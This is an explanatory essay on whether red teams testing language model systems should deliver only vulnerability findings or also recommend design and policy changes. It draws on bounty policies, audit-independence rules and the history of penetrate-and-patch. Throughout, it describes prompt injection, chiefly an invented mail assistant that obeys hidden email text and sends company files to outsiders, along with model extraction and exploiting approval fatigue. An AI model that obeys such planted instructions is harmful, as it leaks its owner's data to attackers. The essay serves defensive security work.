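# What AI Security Testing Should Deliver: Vulnerability Reports or Recommendations for Policy and System Change

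## What a security test of a language model system involves

A security test of a language model system is an authorised attempt to make the system fail in a way that would help an attacker, so that the people who run it learn of the weakness before an attacker does. A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text in response to the text it receives. In a working product, the language model system includes the model, the software that feeds it, the data it can reach, tools such as a search engine or a mail server, the permissions on those tools, and the people who use them. The system's owner is the organisation that builds or runs it and can therefore change it.

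The attackers in such a test are a red team, meaning people or programs that attack with permission to show how the system can fail. The name comes from military war games, where American blue teams played against enemy red teams. Computer security specialists adopted it for people who try to break into a network using an intruder's methods, and AI developers later adopted it more loosely. According to CSET (2025), many people think of an AI red team as a group that tries to get unwanted output from a model. Participants in a December 2024 workshop on AI testing held by CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, generally agreed that the practice involves adversarial methods and acknowledged that it has no established best practices. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) uses a broader working definition, structured testing to identify flaws and vulnerabilities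 in AI systems, and criticizes many current approaches for looking at the model alone and neglecting the production system around it. This is a serious criticism for security because what an attacker gains depends largely on what the rest of the system lets the model do.

### The mail assistant

In an invented example, a company gives its staff a mail assistant that can read incoming mail, open files and send messages. A red team sends an employee a message containing text that the employee cannot see but the model receives. In 18 of 60 runs, the assistant sends a company file to an outside address. This is prompt injection, in which a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction.

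The invented example is close to real practice. CSET's survey of red-teaming tools describes two threat models from real exercises. In one, an enterprise assistant that can read, write and send email and has access to private company data follows hidden instructions to pass that data to attackers.

### From scope to retest

*AI security testing*, a guide from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), sets out eight steps, from defining objectives to retesting the system after repairs. These steps fit into six stages: agreeing on the scope and the attacker model, attacking the system, recording findings, reporting them, fixing the problems, and retesting.

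Before testing begins, the system's owner and the red team write down rules of engagement. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), a position paper largely from Carnegie Mellon University, describes these rules as setting the scope, the attacker to imitate, the red lines, the legal protection for testers, and the timelines for disclosure and publication. The owner also names the reports or demonstrations it wants at the end, so the question of what a test should deliver comes up before the test starts.

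The attacker model (often "threat model") describes who attacks, with what knowledge and access, and what counts as success. For the mail assistant, it might specify an outsider who knows an employee's address, can send mail and has no account at the company. Any company file that leaves without the employee having asked for it would count as success. These choices limit what testers can conclude from the results. CSET points out that a tool that tricks an enterprise assistant into leaking data by email does not fully represent the risk that the same assistant destroys digital infrastructure with no attacker involved.

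OWASP recommends starting with a collection of known attacks, tailoring them to the system, and pairing each with a way to detect success. For example, a helpdesk ticket might contain hidden instructions, in white text on a white background, to retrieve the main database password. The paired check is whether the system retrieves the password and then uses any tool that sends data out. Testers should deliver the malicious text by the route an attacker would use, so that it passes through the same filters. For the mail assistant, that means sending a real message to a real inbox, since text pasted into a chat window would skip the mail software's processing. The model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration should match production. OWASP also advises bypassing the model and sending crafted requests directly to the software that controls the tools, because injection can override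 a restriction that exists only in the model's written instructions.

A finding is one demonstrated weakness, with the evidence needed to reproduce it. The evidence can be a full log of prompts and responses or a summary number, most often the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. For the mail assistant it is 30%. A rate is easier to compare than a log, which quickly becomes unreadable, but it hides variation that the log preserves. The rate is also only as reliable as the method used to decide whether an attempt succeeded. More than half of the evaluation tools in CSET's survey used another AI system as the judge, and their documentation didn't discuss how reliable the scores were. The mail assistant test avoids this problem because success depends only on whether a file left the company. A careful record also lists what the team didn't try.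 OWASP says that "coverage gaps are findings" and wants testers to list untested threat categories explicitly.

Reporting adds a judgment of severity. By OWASP's standard, a system fails the test when the harm is unacceptable given how likely the attack is. For instructions hidden in outside material, that likelihood depends on whether an attacker can get the material in unnoticed, and anyone with an email account can write to an employee. Remediation is everything the owner then does to remove the weakness or reduce its consequences, including deciding how much risk remains. A retest then checks whether the weakness is gone. When a failure shows up in under a third of runs, a few clean runs are weak evidence that it has been fixed. The retest should also include harmless mail, because an assistant that no longer leaks files only because it no longer sends anything has not passed.

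Published accounts seldom cover the whole sequence. Sinha and colleagues drew on an earlier systematic review to compare 99 papers on AI red teams with 69 on conventional cyber red teams. Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component, but none reported a pre-engagement stage or a vulnerability analysis. The cyber papers covered the stages better, but none described an attack on an AI component. Research papers are a poor sample of paid work, where a contract forces some agreement on scope, but they suggest that the attack has received far more attention than the stages before and after it.

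### Who commissions a test, and what they receive

Four kinds of assessment go by overlapping names. The relevant differences are who orders the work, how much the testers can see and what they deliver.

| Kind | Who commissions it | Usual access | What the testers deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | The owner, by contract | The agreed system, including its infrastructure; sometimes accounts or source code | Weaknesses with proof that an attacker could exploit them, their impact, and often a remedy for each |
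| Red team exercise | The owner, using its own staff or outsiders | Whatever the owner grants, sometimes a model before release | Whatever format the owner set: logs, examples, rates, a written account |
| Bug bounty | The owner, through a standing public offer of rewards | Usually the public product, as any user sees it | One report per weakness, usually through a form |
| Third-party audit | Usually the audited company, sometimes because a customer or regulator wants it | Non-public records, staff interviews and, in the deeper audits, the model's internals | An opinion on whether claims are true and practices meet a standard, with recommendations |

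In practice, these kinds of testing overlap, and the boundary between red teaming and penetration testing is the most contested. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) proposes that a red-team scenario becomes a penetration-test finding when it shows that an attacker has a feasible path and that the resulting behaviour violates the system's purpose. For example, an assistant obeying hidden text in a laboratory is a red-team scenario, which becomes a finding when the text arrives in an ordinary email and the assistant sends out a company file.

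Practitioners use "red teaming" to mean different things, so a buyer has to specify which kind of test they want. In the interviews behind *Organization Matters* (2025), people at firms that test other companies' systems under contract described the work as adversarial simulation aimed at technical risks, while several other practitioners stressed catching harmful content before release. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) treats the format of the testers' final output as a design decision, along with the scope, the choice of testers and the versions of the model they can access.

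Bug bounties leave less room for negotiation. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI. OpenAI's bounty form has seven fields, four of them compulsory. Such a short form suits a report of a single weakness much better than an argument about architecture. Google defines four categories of prompt attack and accepts three of them in its programme, sending content violations elsewhere.

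Audits are at the other end. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want outside auditors to verify the safety and security claims of the leading AI developers and to evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. They define an audit report as including recommendations for remediation, so advice is part of what this kind of assessment delivers. They ask for correspondingly deep access. They distinguish black-box access, where evaluators send queries and see only the answers; gray-box access, which adds some internal signals such as the model's intermediate reasoning; and white-box access, which includes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its architecture and its training data. They note that most current third-party evaluations are black-box. Their proposal concerns companies that develop frontier models, so it would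 apply to the supplier of the mail assistant's model, if that supplier is at the frontier, but not to the company that only runs the assistant.

### Why findings about language models are hard to report

Language models often respond differently to the same input, whereas conventional software given the same input in the same state mostly fails the same way each time. If the mail attack succeeds 30% of the time, an engineer who tries it once has a 70% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and three tries will all come up clean about a third of the time. An attacker who sends ten such messages has about a 97% chance of getting at least one file, assuming the runs are independent. Failing to reproduce an attack is therefore weak grounds for dismissing a report, which is why OWASP asks for observed reproduction rates instead of a single pass or fail. CSET calls red-teaming results a snapshot under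 specific conditions: they can prove that a weakness exists but not that none does, and a change to the model or its safeguards may alter the outcome.

Responsibility for a flaw can also be hard to assign. The company with the mail assistant probably bought the model from a supplier, perhaps as part of another firm's product. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, the channel through which the reporter reached it and the location. Most reporting systems collect only the model's name, or leave the rest to free text. Researchers who found a flaw involving several developers asked where to report it, and the answer was often several places, each with its own form. Information about a reported flaw also doesn't reliably reach other developers. Sinha and colleagues recount that researchers disclosed to OpenAI a way of extracting training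 data, which OpenAI patched, and that Google later released models with the same vulnerability.

Who receives a report also limits which fixes can follow from it. Only the supplier can train the next model to resist hidden instructions, but it has no control over the company's file permissions, which the company can change the same day.

The hardest complication is that some weaknesses, such as prompt injection, have no known complete fix. Prompt injection is usually compared with SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a web form, for example, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data apart. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why this fix doesn't carry over. Developers can train a model to prioritise genuine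 instructions, or mark which text is data, but the underlying technology does not distinguish between the two. The post instead describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that someone with fewer privileges can induce to act for them. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* quotes the agency's view that such attacks "may never be totally mitigated in the way SQL injection attacks can be". The passages quoted by The Record describe a residual risk to be managed through design, build and operation.

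Conventional security has a few cases like this. Sinha and colleagues cite Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors that engineers regard as unpatchable in general. The industry patches the specific exploits it knows about, makes attacks harder, and adds other defences around the weak part. For AI, they similarly recommend treating the unpatchable weakness as a vulnerability class, a group of weaknesses that share a cause, and each working attack as an instance of it. The hidden text in the mail is one instance of a class that includes any outside text that can steer an assistant with access to files and the power to send them.

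A good report of an ordinary bug is almost enough to fix it, because the correction follows from the error. The correction follows much less directly from a flaw in a language model system, and a sensible owner could respond to the same 18 leaks with several quite different remedies.

### Four things the red team could deliver

The simplest deliverable is the finding with its evidence and no proposed remedy. It would give the model version and configuration, the permissions on the test account, the message, the logs of all 60 runs, and the outgoing-mail records for the 18 runs in which a file was sent out. The owner can use these to reproduce the failure and judge how bad it is.

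The red team could add a filter that recognises and blocks messages with this kind of hidden text. This is a point repair, a fix that stops the reported attack but leaves its underlying cause in place. The filter may take a day to build and is well worth adding. But the assistant would still read strangers' mail and be able to send files, so an attacker who finds another way to present the instruction could repeat the attack.

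A design change targets the class of attack. The software around the assistant would block it from sending anything outside the organisation once it has read untrusted mail, unless a person confirms. This rule doesn't depend on the model recognising the trick. But most mail from outside is harmless, so staff will have to confirm a great many legitimate replies. People who confirm replies all day stop checking them, and OWASP lists approval fatigue among the things a red team should try to exploit. The rule also doesn't prevent a message from inducing the assistant to delete files.

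The last option is a policy change, in this case requiring a permission review before the company releases any new tool for the assistant. This recommendation comes from root cause analysis, which traces a finding back to the decision or condition that made it possible. The company connected the inbox and the file store and switched on sending, and perhaps nobody was responsible for reviewing the three together. A review might catch a similar combination in a future product, but it doesn't fix the current vulnerability. To recommend it with any confidence, the red team would need to know how the company makes release decisions, which it can't learn from 60 runs against an inbox.

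One document could contain all four. The dispute is over whether the red team should only report its findings and leave the owner to choose the remedy, or also recommend changes to design and policy that would prevent the same kind of failure.

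## The case for reporting vulnerabilities and leaving the remedy to the owner

On the findings-only view, a red team has finished its work when the owner can reproduce the failure, see what an attacker would gain and judge how urgent it is. The owner then chooses the remedy, though testers can still help after filing their report. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that AI developers let outside evaluators stay in contact while the developer reproduces and mitigates a flaw. A tester could then answer questions about the attack for weeks without proposing a repair.

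Hardly anyone argues at length that testers should report vulnerabilities and leave the remedy to the owner. The view is mostly implicit in practice. Bounty programmes pay for demonstrated weaknesses, reporting forms concentrate on describing the flaw, and audit rules stop assessors from consulting for the companies they assess. The people who set up these practices had various purposes and may not have held this view. But the practices suggest four serious arguments for it, about the owner's knowledge, the speed of short reports, the ease of checking a finding and the independence of the tester.

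### The owner knows more about the system

The red team in the invented mail example saw an inbox, a hidden instruction and 18 leaked files. It didn't see, for example, that the sales department sends customers hundreds of files a day, or that another supplier provides the software controlling outgoing mail and changes it twice a year. The choice of remedy depends on facts like these. A rule that a person must confirm every outgoing file would barely affect a legal team that sends three a week, but sales staff would soon be confirming files without looking. The owner can also weigh the leak against its other problems, include the repair in work it has already planned, or switch the feature off for a month. Testers don't bear the expense or disruption of the remedies they recommend, so they have little reason to notice when these outweigh the risk.

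Outside testers often can't identify the cause either. While designing FLARE-AI, an open-source form for reporting one flaw to several organisations at once, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations in the summer of 2025. Academic researchers among them questioned a section on "responsible factors", which relied on the reporter being able to tell whether the training data, a feedback mechanism or the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) had triggered the flaw. An outsider may have no way of knowing this for a closed system. A tester who can't tell whether training or instructions caused a failure is poorly placed to recommend which to change.

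A good report can point towards a remedy without recommending one. The sample report in Longpre and colleagues' paper describes an attack that copied the final layer of weights from two OpenAI models. The attacker combined two options open to any programmer using the models, one that returned the probabilities of possible next words and one that shifted those probabilities. The sample gives the method, the harm and a plan to publish within 30 days, but proposes no repair. An engineer reading it can see that the combination is the problem. OpenAI could withdraw one option, stop customers from using both together, or make the returned numbers less exact. The best choice depends on how paying customers use the options, and OpenAI is the one that can find that out.

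This argument weakens as the tester's access increases. It is strong for an outsider who has only used the public product. It is much weaker for a contracted team with the source code and a week of staff interviews, and weaker still for an in-house red team, whose members may understand the architecture better than the manager who receives their report.

The argument also assumes that the owner understands the weakness. A company that bought its mail assistant as part of another firm's product may know its own business well but know almost nothing about prompt injection. It might block the one message in the report and consider the problem fixed. Owners also don't usually see beyond their own systems. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny, an adviser to FLARE-AI, observes that a reporter who spots a problem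 in one system isn't checking whether other vendors share the same structural weakness, and most owners aren't either. A firm that tests forty assistants a year has a better idea of which repairs have already failed elsewhere.

### Short reports reach the owner sooner

A report that describes a vulnerability without recommending a fix takes less time to write, and more people can write one. A student who has made an assistant leak a file can describe what happened, but fewer people could also say how to rearrange the assistant's permissions.

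The reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared vary widely in how much information they require. OpenAI's bounty form is the shortest, with seven fields. The form used by MITRE ATLAS, a project that catalogues attacks on AI systems, has 53, and one form has 20 compulsory fields. In the consultations, security researchers wanted simple forms because they expected long compulsory ones to put people off. The organisations that receive reports wanted more detail so that they could reproduce a flaw and send it to the right team faster. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, an earlier proposal for outside reporting of AI flaws, had already called for a form that is quick and convenient to complete. FLARE-AI's designers settled on six compulsory fields and up to 30 in all, with later questions depending on earlier answers.

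The published comparison of the 12 systems doesn't show how many ask for a suggested remedy, because its relevant category combines steps "taken or recommended" to reduce, remediate or manage the risk. A form where a company reports having already disconnected a server therefore counts the same as one that invites advice. The designers' description of FLARE-AI's own report lists reproduction steps, evidence files, statistical measures and plans for disclosure, but no field for a proposed remedy.

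Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied how AI vendors handle vulnerability reports and identified nine that actively support AI submissions, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. In their written policies, three of the nine tell researchers to propose mitigations along with their findings.

Shorter forms may plausibly bring in more reports, but the support for this here is the opinion of people who file and receive reports. Longpre and colleagues leave the effect on reporting rates to future research. FLARE-AI can't provide that evidence yet, because at its launch it delivered reports to only a few organisations, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026). The argument also applies only to compulsory advice, since a reporter can leave an optional box for a suggested remedy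 empty with no extra work.

A page of plausible architectural advice used to show that somebody had put in some effort, but a reporter can now generate one in seconds, and an engineer still has to read it. Intigriti's *Vulnerability Report Writing with AI*, guidance from a bounty platform, warns that language models tend to pad reports with unnecessary steps and logs, and tells researchers to validate the reproduction steps themselves. Researchers in the FLARE-AI consultations also worried that near-identical reports, with small variations in the prompt, could flood a recipient. Saving readers' time is probably now the better reason to keep forms short.

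### A finding can be checked

If the company doubts that a message makes its assistant leak files, it can send the message another 60 times and count the leaks. If the true leak rate is 30%, it will usually see between 11 and 25, which is enough to settle the doubt. A recommendation to require confirmation before the assistant sends anything outside the company is harder to check. Someone has to build the change before anyone can test it against attacks, and two competent engineers may disagree about it because they have different views of how patient staff will be with the prompts.

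A bounty programme has to decide quickly which reports deserve a reward, and in a way that strangers will accept as fair. A leaked file is good evidence that a report deserves one. If the programme also paid for advice, it would receive many recommendations and need someone to judge them.

The contrast is less sharp for language models than for ordinary software. Piao and colleagues found five vendors that cited poor reproducibility as a reason for excluding some AI reports. Meta, one of the five, wrote that such issues "cannot consistently be reproduced".

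### What a findings-only channel leaves out

A programme that accepts only demonstrated vulnerabilities has to define a vulnerability, and the definitions leave out a lot. Piao and colleagues looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors drawn from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm. A disclosure policy tells outsiders what they may report and how. They found no public reporting channel for 96 of the vendors, or 36%. About 40% paid for reports through a bounty programme, and 16% had a policy for accepting reports but did not pay for them. Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI risks in their policies.

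The researchers then counted how often those policies placed particular weaknesses in or out of scope. Some of the results were:

| Weakness | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Failures of authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
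| Jailbreaking (getting a model to drop its safety restrictions) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false output presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small. Jailbreaking comes up only 11 times, so its low acceptance rate reflects only the few vendors that took a position on it. It is still fairly clear that vendors readily accept reports of a conventional security problem, where someone has reached data or functions they shouldn't, and are more reluctant when the complaint is about what the model produces.

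Eight of the vendors gave a lack of demonstrable impact as a reason, seven said that the supposed attack was expected behaviour, and four considered the risk low. Google notes in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that full mitigation may be infeasible. OpenAI describes model safety issues in its policy as unsuitable for a bounty because they are not standalone vulnerabilities that can "be fixed directly".

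OpenAI's reason is hard to reconcile with the findings-only view, which is supposed to keep the finding separate from the remedy. The vendor is deciding whether to accept a finding based on its opinion of the available remedies. The reporting channel then excludes weaknesses with no simple patch, although these are the ones that most require an owner to think about permissions and architecture.

The same thing can happen to an observation about design. Suppose a researcher notices, before attacking anything, that the mail assistant can read strangers' messages, open any company file and send mail outside. If the policy requires demonstrated impact, the researcher has nothing to report yet. Once the researcher gets a file out, they can submit a report, but it concerns one message, and the company can close it by blocking that message. The reporting channel has no obvious place for the more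 useful point about the assistant's permissions.

These policies don't show everything vendors do. Piao and colleagues couldn't observe private bounty programmes or internal testing, and a vendor whose policy omits AI may still act on an AI report. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code, although its policy didn't mention AI vulnerabilities. Eight vendors, including OpenAI and GitHub, direct AI issues to a separate channel that pays nothing. The policies also change quickly. More than fifteen companies revised their AI provisions in 2025 before the study's data ended in August, so some of the counts in the table are probably out of date.

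A defender of findings-only reporting can also reply that the problem is the narrow definition of a finding. An owner could accept jailbreaks and dangerous combinations of permissions as findings without asking anyone for a remedy. FLARE-AI works this way. It accepts reports of hazards, meaning conditions that may lead to an incident, as well as vulnerabilities and past incidents. This reply seems right in principle, but paying per finding will keep pushing a programme back towards findings it can verify and close.

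### Testers who judge their own advice

Suppose the red team recommends the confirmation rule, the company builds it, and the same team returns for the retest. If files still leak, the team has to report that its own advice failed. This can affect the result even if the testers are honest, because they choose which attacks to try, how many times to run them and when to stop. Sending the original message another 60 times would probably produce a clean result, but files might still leak if the testers sent a plausible request to an employee who had already approved 40 that morning. Auditors call this conflict a self-review threat, and several professions have rules against it.

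The best-known rules come from financial auditing. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the scandals at the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. As Alles, Kogan and Vasarhelyi describe it, section 201 aimed to stop audit firms from consulting for the companies they audit. A textbook on Pressbooks lists the prohibited services, which include bookkeeping, valuation, acting as the client's internal auditor, and designing and implementing financial information systems. The ban on designing systems is the closest parallel to security testing, because a firm that built the software recording a company's revenue would later have to decide whether to trust that software's figures.

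According to the Journal of Accountancy, even this law let firms provide audit clients with services outside the prohibited list, such as tax work, if the client's audit committee approved. Alles and colleagues add that the regulator's final rules were less definitive than the act about what counts as a non-audit service.

Certification rules go further. The international standard ISO/IEC 17021-1 bans bodies that certify management systems, such as a company's procedures for information security, from selling consultancy on such systems. Their auditors may point out opportunities for improvement but may not recommend specific solutions, which is about as close as any formal rule comes to the findings-only view.

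The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) certifies cloud services for use by United States federal agencies and relies on independent assessors to examine them. Under rules that FedRAMP (2026) launched in June, an assessor may not assess a cloud service within two years of supplying advisory or consulting services for it, unless FedRAMP publishes an exception. An assessor that breaks the rule can lose its recognition. The two-year gap is older than these rules, and FedRAMP's *3PAO Readiness Assessment Report Guide* quotes it from the requirements of the body that accredits the assessors.

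The same package of rules nevertheless allows advice during an assessment. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) lets assessors suggest techniques and procedures that would improve a provider's security, unless this is likely to compromise the assessment's objectivity and integrity. An earlier pilot version, in FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, ruled out advice that "might" compromise them, so the final wording allows somewhat more advice. Under FedRAMP's guidance, assessors may recommend stronger security practices but "should not design the provider's solution and then certify their own work".

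### Recommending an outcome without designing the fix

Other auditors make recommendations as a normal part of the job. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, regularly ends its reports with recommendations to the agencies. Under their professional standards, internal auditors can recommend action or agree on a plan with management. In both cases, the managers decide what to do and remain responsible for it, and the auditor can check back later.

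This is workable because the red team can recommend a result without designing the means. For the mail assistant, it could recommend that no outside message be able to make the assistant send a company file unless an employee approves it. The company could meet that requirement by removing the assistant's ability to send files, by adding a confirmation step, or by using one assistant to read outside mail and another, which never sees that mail, to send files. The red team could test any of these without defending a design of its own, since its recommendation does little more than rule out what the attacker was trying to do.

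A tester who recommends only an outcome still reviews some of their own work at the retest. If the recommended outcome is too narrow, the retest will probably be too narrow as well. A team that thought only about sending files may not check whether a message can still make the assistant delete them. Testers also tend to drift from recommending outcomes to recommending how to achieve them. An owner who hears "no file should leave without an employee's decision" will reasonably ask how to arrange that, and after a few more questions the tester is recommending a particular product. If the tester's firm sells that product, the firm also has a commercial conflict of interest.

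The precedents support this distinction to different degrees because they protect different people. Financial auditors write for investors who can't inspect the accounts themselves. A red team hired by the mail assistant's owner writes for the owner, who wants to know whether the system is safe and already knows who suggested the repair, so strict separation matters less. It matters more once the owner shows a clean retest to a customer or regulator, who is then in much the same position as an investor. The frontier AI audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would need the separation more than a private test does, because they are meant to support claims to outsiders and to include recommendations for remediation.

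Certification is a less useful comparison, although it has the strictest rule. A certification auditor checks a company against written requirements, so a company that is told it fails one can read it to learn what it has to achieve. Security testing of language model systems has no comparable set of settled requirements, and an owner can't tell from a report of 18 leaks in 60 runs what would be good enough. A red team that declined to state even the desired outcome would therefore give its client less guidance than a certification auditor does.

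FedRAMP is the nearest comparison. Its assessors examine running technical systems, including code where necessary. Under its new 20x route, the provider chooses its own security measures and the assessor checks that they work. FedRAMP says that "collaboration does not weaken independence". But the final rules are only a few months old. FedRAMP piloted 20x first and, according to its *Propelling Change* (2026), planned to open the 20x application pipelines under the 2026 rules in August. FedRAMP assessors also mostly check a provider's claims about its own measures, whereas a red team looks for an attack that nobody has listed.

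That last difference makes self-review a bigger problem for language models than for most software. When a programmer repairs a SQL injection with parameterised queries, another programmer can read the code and confirm the repair. A retest of the mail assistant depends much more on how inventive the testers' attacks are. If the testers hope their own remedy will succeed, they may be slightly less inventive than before, and that can be enough to miss a remaining flaw. It therefore helps a good deal if someone who didn't give the advice does the retest, even if that person works for the same firm.

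Withholding advice doesn't remove conflicts of interest either. A bounty hunter paid per report earns more if a vulnerability class stays open and yields a new instance every month than if a design change closes it. Most hunters may never think about it that way, but the payment scheme gives them no reason to help close the class. Having different people recommend a change and retest it addresses the self-review problem directly, but it requires paying a second tester to learn the system.

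## The case for recommending changes to system design

Suppose the red team keeps testing the mail assistant after the first leak. It hides the same instruction in a PDF attachment, a calendar invitation and the signature of a customer enquiry, then puts it in plain view in a long message in Portuguese. Each version gets a file out some of the time, so the report now lists five findings, each with its own evidence and severity rating. The company's engineers write a filter for each one. A month later the tracker shows no open findings, but the assistant can still read a stranger's text, open any company file and send email outside the company.

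The argument for recommending design changes starts from cases like this, where all five findings have the same cause. The model may follow instructions in any text it reads, and nobody knows how to patch that. Listing only the five findings understates the risk, because far more attacks would work than the team had time to try, and may lead developers to make five repairs that leave the cause in place. On this view, the report should also name the vulnerability class and recommend a design that limits what any attack in the class can achieve.

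The argument holds only if the five findings share a cause and that cause can't be patched. If they came from five unrelated programming errors, a list would be the right format. If they came from one error that a programmer could correct, as with SQL injection, the owner would need to know about the error but wouldn't need to redesign the system around it.

### Penetrate and patch

Computer security specialists had much the same argument in the 1970s about computers that many people used at once. The US Air Force wanted users with different security clearances to share a computer, so the operating system had to keep some users from reading secret files. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the conclusions of a panel that the Air Force had commissioned to write a research plan. The panel worried that a malicious user with a legitimate account could write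 programs to get around the controls. Commercial systems offered little protection against this because their designers had planned only for accidents, and the panel saw no way to fix that with local patches.

The panel also doubted the value of tiger teams, the name then used for red teams. A team's results depended heavily on who was in it, and fixing the flaws it found gave no assurance that it had found them all. If a team failed to get in, which had not happened with any team the panel knew of, the owner still would not know whether the system was secure.

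The panel's alternative was a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. It must be tamper-proof, run on every attempt, and be small enough to analyse and test completely. The panel used these three conditions to diagnose GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it mostly stopped checking when the operating system acted on the user's behalf. The operating system and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to check completely. Unlike a list of successful break-ins, this diagnosis explains why GCOS III would keep producing flaws.

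Schell (1979), in *Computer Security*, called the usual approach a "penetrate and patch treadmill". Schell was an Air Force officer who had taken part in several tiger teams, and he thought the Multics operating system had the best security design the teams had encountered. After one team broke into Multics, Honeywell produced a new Multics computer that corrected all the implementation flaws in the team's report. The team broke in again, through a flaw that the corrections had introduced. Schell argued that security holes mostly come from oversights in a difficult design problem, so the people who fix them are likely to make further oversights. He also found that new testers tended to discover new holes after earlier teams had found all they could.

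In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) looked back on their evaluation of Multics, which the Air Force published in 1974. The Air Force had proposed a project to improve the system's security, but Honeywell declined because it considered Multics secure enough already. The Air Force then had Multics tested to show that it needed significant improvements. The evaluation suggested enhancements that would make Multics adequate in fairly benign surroundings, but concluded that "restructuring is essential" before anyone used it in an open environment. The restructured system would have a security kernel, a small core that implements the reference monitor and that evaluators can verify. Honeywell had turned down the design proposal without findings to support it, which is a good reason for a red team to deliver both findings and design recommendations.

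The recommendations had mixed results. Honeywell made the enhancements part of the standard product, and in 1985 the improved Multics earned a B2 rating from the National Computer Security Center, which evaluated systems for the US government. Work on the kernel version also began, but the Air Force stopped it in August 1976.

Much of this history comes from Schell, who managed the Air Force programme behind Anderson's study, co-wrote the Multics evaluation, and published his 1979 article after the Air Force had cancelled the kernel work he favoured. All his examples come from tests he took part in, and one bad set of corrections doesn't show how often patches introduce new flaws. But the panel's reasoning about tiger teams doesn't depend on any of these cases.

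### Weaknesses that nobody can patch

The 1970s reformers could state which users were allowed to read which files and then build a small program to enforce those rules. Nobody has a comparable way to state and enforce which sentences a language model should obey. Sinha and colleagues cite an older case of the same difficulty, adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that an image classifier gets them wrong. Researchers have studied these for over a decade and made little progress in preventing them.

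Their proposal to report classes separately from instances borrows from conventional security, which keeps two catalogues. Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists kinds of mistake, and Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) numbers each vulnerability in a specific product. For the mail assistant, the five attacks would be five instances under one class entry. The filters would close the instances, but the tracker would still show the class entry as open until the company changed what the assistant can do.

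People stop looking at an entry that never closes. For a class of vulnerability with no patch, it would help to record the worst thing an attack could currently achieve. If the entry changed from "an outsider can obtain any company file" to "an outsider can put false information in a summary" after a design change, a manager could see that the change had helped, even though the model is as easy to fool as before.

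Sinha and colleagues also want red teams to promote designs that don't rely on the model being perfectly secure. They cite earlier research on dependable computing for the claim that a system with the right controls can be secure even if some of its components aren't. Components that are safe individually can also be dangerous together, as the mail assistant's three ordinary functions are.

Changes to system design are somewhat urgent. The Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to tell each other where to send internet traffic, is inherently insecure, but the internet depends on it too much to replace it. Sinha and colleagues argue that AI systems aren't yet locked into insecure designs like this, so the industry can still standardise on better ones. That gets harder with every company that connects an assistant to its mail and files and builds its working habits around it.

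David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, the post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, makes a similar argument from the history of SQL injection. Security researchers described the attack in the 1990s, but it peaked only around 2010, when many websites already depended on SQL databases and few had protected themselves. Better defaults came only after a decade of break-ins and leaks, and the attack is now rare. David C fears that prompt injection will follow the same course. The comparison may be too hopeful, because the better defaults against SQL injection included a complete fix, and a model that only predicts the next piece of text has nowhere to apply one.

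David C's advice applies directly to the five filters. He warns against blocking known bad phrases because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. He advises designers to concentrate on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary software that limits what the system can do whatever the model produces.

A red team should also change how it rates severity. David C defines the potential impact of prompt injection as the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the system's tools. By that measure, the company should consider not only the leak rate but also what a stranger could do if they could open any of its files and send mail from inside the company. If the potential harm is unacceptable even after the owner has reduced the risk, David C suggests that the system may not be a good use for a language model. "Don't connect this assistant to outgoing mail" is therefore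 a legitimate design recommendation, and often the cheapest.

### What a usable recommendation contains

An engineer can't use a recommendation to "strengthen defences against prompt injection". To write a usable one, testers need to assume that the model will sometimes obey the attacker and specify what the surrounding software should then prevent. For the mail assistant, they would probably recommend limiting its permissions, separating outside text from the part that chooses actions, and requiring confirmation for irreversible steps.

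David C repeats a rule for permissions from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. For example, a company's assistant shouldn't be able to open the company's files while it is handling a stranger's message, because the stranger can't open them.

An employee might ask the assistant to summarize the message at nine o'clock and to attach the budget to a reply an hour later. The stranger's text may still be in the model's working context by then, so the restriction has to last as long as the text does. A colleague may also forward the message, in which case the attacker's words arrive from an internal address. The software therefore has to track where text originally came from, because checking the sender's address isn't enough.

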